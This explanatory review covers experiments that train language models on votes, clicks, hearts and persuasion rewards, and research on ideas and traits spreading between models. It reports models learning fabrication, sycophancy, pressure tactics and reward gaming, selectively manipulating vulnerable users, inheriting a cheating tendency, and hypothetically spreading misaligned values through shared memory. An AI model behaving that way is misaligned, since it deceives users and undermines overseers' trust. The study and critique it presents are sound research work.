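A model trained on a reward for spread might learn to deceive people, or it might learn only a catchy style. Researchers and companies have trained language models on several kinds of audience reaction, including simulated votes, clicks on advertisements and hearts that users leave on a chatbot's messages. Nearly all of these rewards measure people's first response to a message, and very few depend on whether they pass it on.

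### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to compete for an audience also makes it less honest. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves all the competitors worse off. El and Zou trained two small open models of about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. In the sales task, the model reads an Amazon product description and writes a pitch. In the elections task, it turns a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it reads a news article and writes a post meant to get as many likes as possible. All three prompts instructed the model to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

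Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20 characters in the audience. El and Zou print two of the character descriptions, both of film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each item, GPT-4o-mini read two competing messages, wrote down what the character thought of them and chose one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about an item, and the researchers keep the one that most of the characters chose. They then train the model to reproduce the winning messages, along with the reasoning it wrote before each one. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the characters' comments on the two messages. Unlike votes, these comments may show which part of a message appealed to the reader.

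Neither method rewards accuracy. Suppose 2% of a model's drafts contain an invented figure, and such a draft beats an accurate one 80% of the time. About 3.2% of the winning drafts will then contain one, so the model learns from texts that are slightly less accurate than its drafts overall. The instruction to stay faithful affects what the model writes, but the audience doesn't enforce it.

After training, El and Zou paired each model's messages with those of its untrained version and had the audience choose. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. They also had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. They define disinformation as any number or quantitative claim missing from the source text, so the table lists it as "unsupported numbers".

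| Measure (%) | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
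| Elections: unsupported numbers | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 percentage points in sales with rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% increase came with text feedback. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote gain is from Llama trained with text feedback, which produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The abstract's figures for those harms are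 from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. When each gain is matched with the harms from the same model and training method, the election claim is still fairly well supported, but the sales claim is weaker for the model with the biggest gain.

The abstract's social media figures all come from one model, Qwen with text feedback. Its win rate rose by 7.5 points, and it produced 188.6% more disinformation, as the share of its posts with unsupported numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular. The two models finished with similar rates, and Qwen's relative increase is large partly because it started from very few cases.

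The paper's example of disinformation is a post about a bombing in Quetta that puts the death toll at 80, when the article reported at least 78. This error is much milder than the word "disinformation" suggests. The check also misses falsehoods that don't involve numbers. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 88 of 100 messages, and disagreed most often about unsafe encouragement.

### Whether the falsehoods won the votes

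Most of the harms El and Zou measured are too rare to explain their models' success, although they describe the results as a bargain in which models trade honesty for success. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing unsupported numbers rose by 3.1 percentage points. If each of those extra posts had won all its votes instead of half, the win rate would have risen by about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation accounts for at most 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain. Populist language is more common and could account for up to half of Qwen's gain in elections.

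Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes that GPT-4o did not flag, such as a livelier style. The unsupported numbers may be a by-product of that style, or even of the training procedure, since choosing the better of two drafts can at most double how often a feature appears in the training texts, while Qwen's rate nearly tripled. El and Zou compared the trained models with the original ones and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen drafts, which would have shown how much of the change was due to the audience's preferences.

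The choice of audience also affected the harms. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' win rates improved about as much as before, and populism and misrepresentation rose again. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Across the 20 combinations of model, method and harm, harm increased in 18 with the film characters and in 13 with the demographic profiles.

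For the sales task, El and Zou also showed 38 human participants pairs of descriptions of 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the sales pitches appeal to real people too, though slightly weaker than the paper's statistical test implies, because the test treats each person's 25 or so choices as independent. The result doesn't show how people would respond to the speeches and posts, or whether they would prefer an inaccurate pitch.

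The study measures a message's appeal on first exposure, not its spread, because nobody in it reshares anything. In Heylighen's formula, that appeal affects assimilation. The forced choice doesn't give a rate of assimilation, though, because one message always wins, even when a real reader would have scrolled past both. El and Zou also point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Readers who noticed the wrong death toll might stop following the account, which the characters could not do.

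### Persuading a simulated jury

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used stronger training and a task in which fabrication is easier to detect. Their 1,221 cases come from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A language model acts as the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. A second, larger model acts as the juror and, after each of three exchanges, states the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward is essentially the change in that probability, so moving the juror from 10% to 70% earns 0.6.

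When the juror's initial belief was 10%, training increased the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with four billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, which El and Zou had also used. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The average number of different misaligned tactics per case rose by more than 25%. These tactics included distorting real evidence and pressuring the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Fabrication also increased in two tasks that were not part of the training, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

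In this experiment, the harmful tactics do seem related to success. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, pressure and fabrication were among the tactics most positively associated with the juror's final belief, though logical argument was also associated with success. A reward based only on belief is the same whichever tactic produced the belief, so training strengthens whichever tactics the model happens to try successfully.

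A fabrication is a lie only if the model could tell that it was false. To test this, the researchers showed models some fabricated claims and asked whether they were true. One claim, about the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, was that nobody had reported a phantom that night. Models from later in training were worse at recognising the same fabrications, and all the models did worse when they had to answer as the prosecutor. Some of the falsehoods were therefore probably mistakes. The argument for harm in the previous section assumes a system that recognises when a falsehood would help it, but training for persuasion can apparently increase falsehood even when the system doesn't recognise this.

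### What reduces the harm

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced their use at first, as did training on clean examples beforehand, but both effects faded once the models were trained for persuasion. In some cases, a model correctly identified a tactic as forbidden in its written reasoning but still used it in its message. Teaching the models to detect fabrications gave them nearly perfect scores on a detection test but barely changed their use of misaligned tactics.

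Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from it for each kind of misaligned tactic that a judge model found in a conversation. This penalty deters fabrication only if the judge catches it often enough. The penalty is also the same however many claims the model fabricates, so it doesn't discourage a second fabrication after the first.

Training with the penalty cut the number of misaligned tactics by more than half, but it also limited how much more persuasive the models became. The average change in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter with the penalty. Without it, the change grew by three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger. Starting the penalised training from clean examples by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced misaligned tactics further and made the models more persuasive. The same judge set the penalties and measured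 the improvement, so the models may partly have learned tactics that it overlooks.

Whoever runs the competition can also change what wins. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulates website owners who rewrite their pages so that AI search engines will cite them. The ranking method it proposes rewards facts that sources support and penalises suspected manipulation. In the simulations, this method led owners to make more substantive rewrites and improved the search engines' answers, while the owners' pages kept about the same exposure. A search engine can check a page against its sources before ranking it, which the film characters in El and Zou's experiment could not do.

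### Clicks, hearts and thumbs-up

Advertisers were training text generators on audience reactions before the current generation of chatbots. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes many studies that optimised text for click-through rate, the share of people who click on an advertisement after seeing it. A 2020 approach paired texts from the same group of advertisements if their click-through rates differed by more than 10%, then trained a model to turn the lower-scoring text in each pair into the higher-scoring one.

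A company can also select texts without changing the model that writes them. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes how Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, chose subject lines for its e-mails. A language model wrote several versions based on what users had posted, and a second model, trained on past user behaviour, picked the one it predicted would get the most engagement. Carefully designed prompts alone did not reliably make the language model write more engaging lines. Nextdoor also asked the language model to summarise or refine users' words, which helped prevent it from inventing things.

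*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained the language model itself. The model, AdLlama, has seven billion parameters and writes versions of advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several texts for the same advertisement, so Meta could compare how many clicks different wordings got for the same product. It trained a reward model to give higher scores to texts that got more clicks, and used those scores to train AdLlama. Meta would have had good reason to use purchases instead, but purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal. AdLlama's training therefore rewards clicks, whether or not people buy the product, remember it or tell anyone about it.

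*RELATE* (2026) goes further by rewarding the model for its conversion rate, the share of people who do what the advertiser wants, such as buying something. The reward also covers quality and diversity, so the model can't earn the highest score by repeating one successful formula.

Users can also give chatbots feedback by rating their answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulation and deception when these earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. This makes the problem easy to miss, because an inspector who reads 30 random conversations has about a 55% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable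 user.

Wei and colleagues cite later work, from 2026, in which dishonesty spread to subjects unrelated to the original training and interactions with biased users could make a model less honest. But all these findings came from experiments, and the vulnerable users in Williams and Carroll's study were simulated.

Meta ran an experiment with real users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can put a heart on a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined its scores with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on about a million real prompts. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, an increase from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

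The chatbot also said goodbye more often, with the share of messages containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. When one user typed gibberish, it answered every message with another farewell. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data, so the model learned to produce a sign that a conversation had gone well. But the goodbyes can explain only about two percentage points of the 28% increase. Han and colleagues think the main change was a warmer, more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

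OpenAI had a more serious problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

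The company's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It changed the model's instructions late on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

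The update also changed the model's memory and its use of recent data. OpenAI said each change might have contributed, so the case doesn't establish how much the ratings mattered. It does show that testing a model by user approval can favour the same fault that training on user approval produces, because a user who enjoys flattery will probably rate it well in both testing and training.

### AI systems as persuaders

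Experiments on persuasion measure whether an answer changes people's minds, whereas ratings show only whether they like it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

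The main reason seems to be that AI systems can supply more information more quickly. When the researchers limited a system to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. This fits experiments that Hackenburg and other colleagues published in 2025. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the number of facts in an answer affected persuasion more than tailoring it to the listener or using a larger model. In those experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People in a conversation can easily notice how many facts they hear, but can't check them all.

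Persuasion corresponds to assimilation (the A in Heylighen's formula) or to transmissibility. A more persuasive argument doesn't necessarily spread further, because people may not repeat it as effectively as the AI system presented it. An argument that works because it contains forty facts may be much less persuasive when a listener who remembers three of them repeats it to a friend.

A persuasive system can also win many adopters for an idea that spreads poorly by itself. If it talks to a million people and convinces 5% of them, the idea gains 50,000 adopters. If each adopter then convinces half a person on average, the total approaches 100,000. Because the idea's fitness among people is below one, it would need more conversations with the system to keep growing.

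### Rewards closer to resharing

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, came closer to rewarding spread. Their prototype, Walter, trains a language model to write posts about articles, using data from the social network Bluesky. They choose an article and collect posts that real users have written about it. They score each post by its likes, replies and reposts, giving reposts the most weight. They then subtract the author's usual score, so that a post doesn't look good merely because its author is popular.

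The model's own posts never appear on Bluesky during training. Its reward depends on how closely its draft resembles successful posts. For each existing post, a program multiplies the post's similarity to the draft by the post's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest product becomes the reward. Suppose a draft has a similarity of 0.9 to an average post with a score of 0.5, and 0.6 to the most successful post, which has a score of 1. The products are 0.45 and 0.6, so the reward is 0.6.

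This avoids having to publish thousands of drafts, but it assumes that posts with similar meanings would spread equally well. The experiments with parallel music charts suggest that the same song can succeed in one setting and fail in another. A draft that repeats a successful post with the wrong death toll would earn almost the same reward as an accurate one. Krishnan and Evans reported better content and more stable training, but had not yet done a comprehensive evaluation.

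*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) also trains a model on past successes, in this case the most-liked YouTube comments. It compares this model with one trained on randomly chosen comments, a control that El and Zou's study lacked. A program that predicts engagement gave the first model's comments a score of 7.25 and the second's 2.20. Training on popular comments therefore raised predicted engagement, but nobody posted the comments to see whether people liked them.

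All of these experiments optimise one writer against a fixed audience or a fixed record of how an audience behaved. On a real platform, other writers would copy whatever worked, and readers might tire of it. *CHASE* (2026) studies this kind of repeated adaptation among web pages that compete for a higher rank, where changing one page alters the competition for the rest.

### How far the predictions hold

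The experiments mostly let models control only the message, one of the six things that a spread-seeking system could change. Within that limit, they support the prediction that rewarding approval or persuasion can increase falsehood, flattery and pressure, including in models prompted to be accurate. The effect was very large in the simulated trials, small or inconsistent in much of El and Zou's study, and serious enough in ChatGPT for OpenAI to withdraw an update. Meta's chatbot also learned a weak way to inflate the measure itself by saying goodbye, which earned hearts without making its answers more useful.

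There is much less evidence for the slower and more elaborate strategies. A sales pitch or a three-round trial is too short for a model to change what its audience wants and later benefit from the change. None of the models could open accounts or pay popular users to repeat a message. The simulated jurors had nobody to pass an argument on to, so a tactic that persuaded them but made them unwilling to repeat the argument would still have earned the full reward.

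The results also give little reason to think that these models had approval, let alone spread, as a goal. Saying goodbye to someone who types gibberish looks like a habit that had earned hearts elsewhere. Williams and Carroll's models did adjust their behaviour to the user, but a model could learn one habit for vulnerable users and another for everyone else without planning anything. To tell a habit from a goal, researchers could warn a trained model that its new readers check every figure and reject posts that contain errors, then see whether it stops inventing numbers.

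## Ideas that spread through AI systems

In the experiments described so far, language models wrote the messages, and people or simulated people were the audience. A model can also take up an idea and pass it on, which makes it a host.

An idea has more clearly spread to a model if the model brings it up or acts on it without being asked than if the model can only repeat it. A large model can recite almost any well-known doctrine on request, along with the arguments against it. An AI system can hold an idea in several places.

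| Where the idea is | How it gets there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Training | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| The current conversation | A user, a web page or another program supplies it | Until the conversation ends |
| Saved memory, such as notes the system can read later | The system or its user writes it down | Until somebody deletes it |

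All four factors in Heylighen's formula change when the host is a model. People assimilate an idea one at a time, but a single training run can give it to a model that then takes part in millions of conversations. An idea in the parameters doesn't fade between conversations as a human memory does, though it can disappear suddenly if the developer withdraws the model. Transmission is usually tiny, because a chatbot's answer normally has one reader, but frequent expression can make up for this. Suppose a model has 50 million conversations a day and mentions an idea in one of every 10,000. If 2% of the 5,000 people who read about it adopt it, the idea gains 100 human hosts a day, even if none of them repeats it.

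Conversations with the same AI model also tend to contain the same mistakes. When many people retell a story, they make different errors, so a listener can notice some of them by comparing versions. Copies of one model may all leave out the same qualification, in which case comparing their answers would not reveal the omission.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, each with a pitch written by a person or by a model. On average, the models favoured the items with model-written pitches more often than people did. A model may therefore be more likely to accept an idea if another model has put it into words.

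### Retelling from model to model

Psychologists have long studied retelling with a version of the telephone game, in which each person passes a story to the next. Acerbi and Stubbersfield did the same with language models in 2023. Human chains tend to keep negative information better than positive, social information better than other kinds, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that don't. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that models show many of the same biases when they summarise the same material, and notes that models learned from human writing.

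Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors, the forms towards which repeated retelling pulls a text. They used six models and 20 texts by people, and ran chains of 50 steps. At every step a model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Software scored each version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. The researchers then fitted a line to the scores:

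final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between 0 and 1, repeated chains converge on an attractor, a score of I / (1 − s), and the strength of its pull is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, the attractor is 0.5 and its strength is 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 rises to 0.3 after one chain and 0.46 after a second, while a cheerful one that starts at 1 falls to 0.6 and then 0.52.

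Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor of this kind. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. Attractors were stronger when the instructions left more freedom, so texts drifted most when models continued them and least when models rephrased them. Some models shortened texts and others lengthened them. A single retelling did not reliably predict the results of a longer chain. In one comparison, Mistral's first version was less toxic than Llama's, but by the ninth step the Llama chain was much less toxic.

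These models are now old, but newer ones also change what they pass on. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 chains for each text. One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. By the end, the article was about 50 words long and kept an average of 8.8 of the 26 details that the researchers could track. Most of the losses came in the first 20 calls. The city's name always survived and the cost usually did, but quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared within a few calls.

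Another test used ten texts about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but after 100 steps all ten were close to 4.4, so a reader at the end of the chain could hardly have told speculation from proven fact. A third test started with a balanced text that presented three points of view on data privacy. On average, fewer than one of them was still recognisable at the end. Readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

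The instruction at each step was to share "the important parts" of the text, so some of the shortening was what the researchers had asked for. The chains also don't show which texts would outcompete others, because every text had exactly one successor at every step. In terms of the Price equation, they measure transformation but not selection. Even so, transformation could matter a great deal for memes that people spread because of strong feelings. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the chains muted emotion, especially morally charged negative emotion, the kind that helped some political messages spread on Twitter. If models summarise such messages before people see them, a meme may lose the emotion that made people repeat it.

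### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes one model passes on a trait to another through text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then use the remaining lists to train a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction about owls. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student often says owls.

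A person reading the lists would learn nothing about owls. The trait passes because the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and a student with the same starting parameters can match those numbers by changing in a similar way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. A steering vector is a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity that makes some behaviour more likely. Preferences that researchers could not produce with such an adjustment, including those for raccoons and frogs, did not pass to students. The adjustments also worked less reliably on text from a different model.

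This limits how far such a trait can spread. In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has different starting parameters. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing numbers, and its trait spreads to other models, but the answers often contain faint traces of it that a careful reader can detect. Memetic fitness always depends on the population, and here the dependence is extreme, because a list of numbers that changes one model may have almost no effect on another.

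Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a common shortcut in which developers train a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the model's own parameters unchanged. They found that medium-sized adapters transferred the preference best and that training the whole model did not transfer it at all. The effect also depended heavily on context. A student trained with an instruction naming it as Qwen mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the same instruction present, but in only about 13% without it. The untrained model did so in 9%.

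Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison after tuning the training speed separately for each adapter size. The smallest adapters now worked best. After training on about 26,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained the whole model. Training the whole model also transferred preferences, but it required far more data. Developers often use penalties that keep a model close to its starting point to prevent unintended changes, but here the penalties made the effect stronger. The researchers suspect that these constraints favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to match its numbers.

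More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student, though incompletely. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did this for 23.5% of women's names and never for men's. In a chess environment where a player could win only by cheating, a teacher that always tried to cheat produced students that tried in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model.

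Losses like these would compound if each student went on to teach the next. If every generation kept 58% of the previous one's tendency to cheat, the third student would try to cheat in about 20% of games, not far above the untrained model's rate. A trait that weakens this quickly would persist only if something restored it, such as developers selecting the models that show it most strongly.

The student may not acquire its teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much each teacher's trait raised the probability of every other trait in the student. Traits formed clusters, and a teacher sometimes raised the probability of another trait more than that of its own. This is low copying fidelity in Dawkins's sense, so a student's traits may be an unreliable guide to its teacher's.

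### Spiral personas

Personas can also spread without training. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners seemed to have formed unusual relationships with a chatbot. She called one recurring type the Spiral Persona because so many of these personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awakening.

In a typical case, the user later reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" in April 2025. In May, the user introduced the persona on Reddit, often with a long statement in its words, and gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests. By summer, the chatbot was writing most of the posts. Many users also shared what Lopez calls seeds, short texts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others shared "spores", which record a particular persona so it can continue elsewhere,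 or published manifestos partly meant for the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half produced a persona of this kind.

She found almost no such cases before January 2025. The number of cases rose sharply at the start of April and fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of them. Users campaigned for its return, and OpenAI brought it back within days.

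Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user. She thinks most of the personas were parasitic, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, though many cases seemed harmless and one may have prevented a suicide. She considers several explanations for their behaviour, including that they sincerely want friendship and that they are deliberately preparing a takeover. She thinks it most likely that the parasitic behaviour mostly emerged without a plan, as it does in biological parasites, and that most of the personas are not malicious.

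Her evidence shows that people circulated such texts and that similar personas appeared in many places. It can't show how common Spiral Personas were, or what share of them encouraged users to post, because she could find only people who posted about them. Studies of famous chain e-mails have the same problem.

### Selection for spread and its rivals

Some features of the personas may have become more common because they led people to copy the personas. But other explanations could account for much of the evidence, and they make different predictions.

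| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Users' own wishes | Personas reflect what their users believe and hope for |
| Sycophancy | Cases rise and fall with how readily a model agrees with its users |
| Shared training data | The same themes appear for users who have never seen a seed |
| Selection for spread | Texts that lead more people to share them make up a growing share of those in circulation |

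A commenter on Lopez's post argued that users' beliefs matter. Someone who thinks a conscious being is asking for help has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, the commenter said, and describing the Bible as a text that infects people would do little to explain Christianity. Another commenter replied that claims of consciousness can help a persona spread whether or not they are true. These positions are compatible, because a claim can spread only by affecting what people believe or do. Lopez answered that a user's good intentions don't make a harmful relationship less parasitic, and that many users were also acting out of a sense of importance the chatbot had encouraged.

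Lopez found a few personas that opposed the spiral doctrine, and these seemed to mirror their users. But users with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, and their own wishes can't easily explain this overlap.

The dates only loosely fit sycophancy as an explanation. The rise began weeks before the late-April update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. Lopez suspects an earlier update, on 27 March, which may also have made the model more agreeable. The August decline fits any explanation that depends on GPT-4o, and it is weak evidence against the idea that the seeds could sustain the phenomenon by themselves.

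Lopez's evidence also supports shared training data as an explanation. She reports that some users were upset to find that others had published "their" insights, and concludes that the main themes arose independently in most cases. If so, the similarity came from the model, much as different people reconstruct a half-remembered story in the same way. She also notes that the themes resemble the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic's Claude models tended towards in some conversations. Whether the similarity comes from the model or from spread can become harder to test over time, because posts about spirals may enter the training data of later models. A persona could then appear in a fresh conversation because earlier personas had spread.

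Detecting selection would require following the seeds as Bennett and his co-authors followed chain letters. Suppose 20% of seeds ask readers to share them. If each of these leads to three new postings and every other seed leads to one, the seeds that ask to be shared will make up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, of the next round. If users instead get their personas straight from the model, and seeds have no effect on what they post, the share should stay near 20%. An experiment could also give comparable users seeds that differ only in the request to share, then count what each group posts.

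*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay by Raymond Douglas, argues that the underlying pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. In biology, a parasite that depends on lasting contact with its host does badly if it disables the host too soon. The essay predicts by analogy that personas that survive through long private relationships should become less harmful, while patterns that depend on their users only long enough to post something can do more damage. Patterns that reach new models through training data depend even less on their users.

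Douglas also predicted that within about a year, different variants would specialise in different ways of spreading, and that features that help a persona survive copying, such as a wish to continue existing, would outlast decorative ones such as spirals. If the personas still look much the same in late 2026, he would take that as evidence against strong selection. The test is weaker if few people are involved, because there may have been too few rounds of copying for differences to develop. Specialisation alone wouldn't prove selection, because users might deliberately adapt their texts to each website.

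### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments and votes, and humans are "welcome to observe", according to its home page. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that the page at one point listed over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, which means that over a million agents had never written a post.

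*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises some of the studies of activity on the site. Jiang and colleagues classed 27% of 44,000 posts as harmful, with more of them in discussions of governance. Williams and Ferdinand found that interactions linked nearly all active agents within a day, so a meme could have reached almost all of them. But agents replied to one another far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky, which suggests that they mostly broadcast. Zhang and colleagues described the site's apparent religions and governments as superficial.

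*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, about 260 times as many per post as the rest. Weng and her co-authors' simulation showed that such inequality can arise even if no idea is fitter than another. An upvote also doesn't show that an agent retained anything from a post. A better test would be whether agents that had read about an idea on Moltbook later used it in their work elsewhere. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site was only a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online.

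It is also unclear how much of the text the agents produced on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says that no humans took part in the interactions. That is too strong, because people could tell their agents what to post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says more cautiously that the site's interface limited direct human participation and that agents "may operate autonomously". The security company Wiz, in a report cited by *Form Without Function* (2026), went further and called Moltbook a social network that "any human can control". If a person wrote a popular manifesto and told an agent to post it, its success would be some evidence of what agents vote for, but little evidence of what they invent. A study of how memes arise among agents would have to separate such posts from the rest.

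### Memes in the minds of AI systems

The agents' ideas on Moltbook mattered mainly to observers, but such ideas would matter more if they could change an AI system's goals. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested that this might happen in highly capable minds. He compares human minds to sailing ships and memes to their crews. Knowing whether merchants or pirates are aboard helps more in predicting where a ship will go than knowing the size of its hold. If AI systems are similar, their behaviour may depend on which memes they have encountered since training, and a test before release could miss memes that spread only once many systems are in use.

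A critic objected that people's susceptibility to memes doesn't show that AI systems will share it. Kokotajlo replied that he was only raising the possibility. Language models do change their behaviour in response to what they read, as the seeds show, but most of these changes end with the conversation. A lasting change needs further training or some form of memory.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers what could happen if many copies of a model shared a long-term memory. One copy might occasionally object to how its developer treats AI systems and leave a note urging later copies to act on the objection. Copies that read the note may become more likely to write similar ones, so a rare attitude could become common without retraining. Values that concern long-term influence might spread more easily, because they give a copy a reason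 to pass them on. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples yet.

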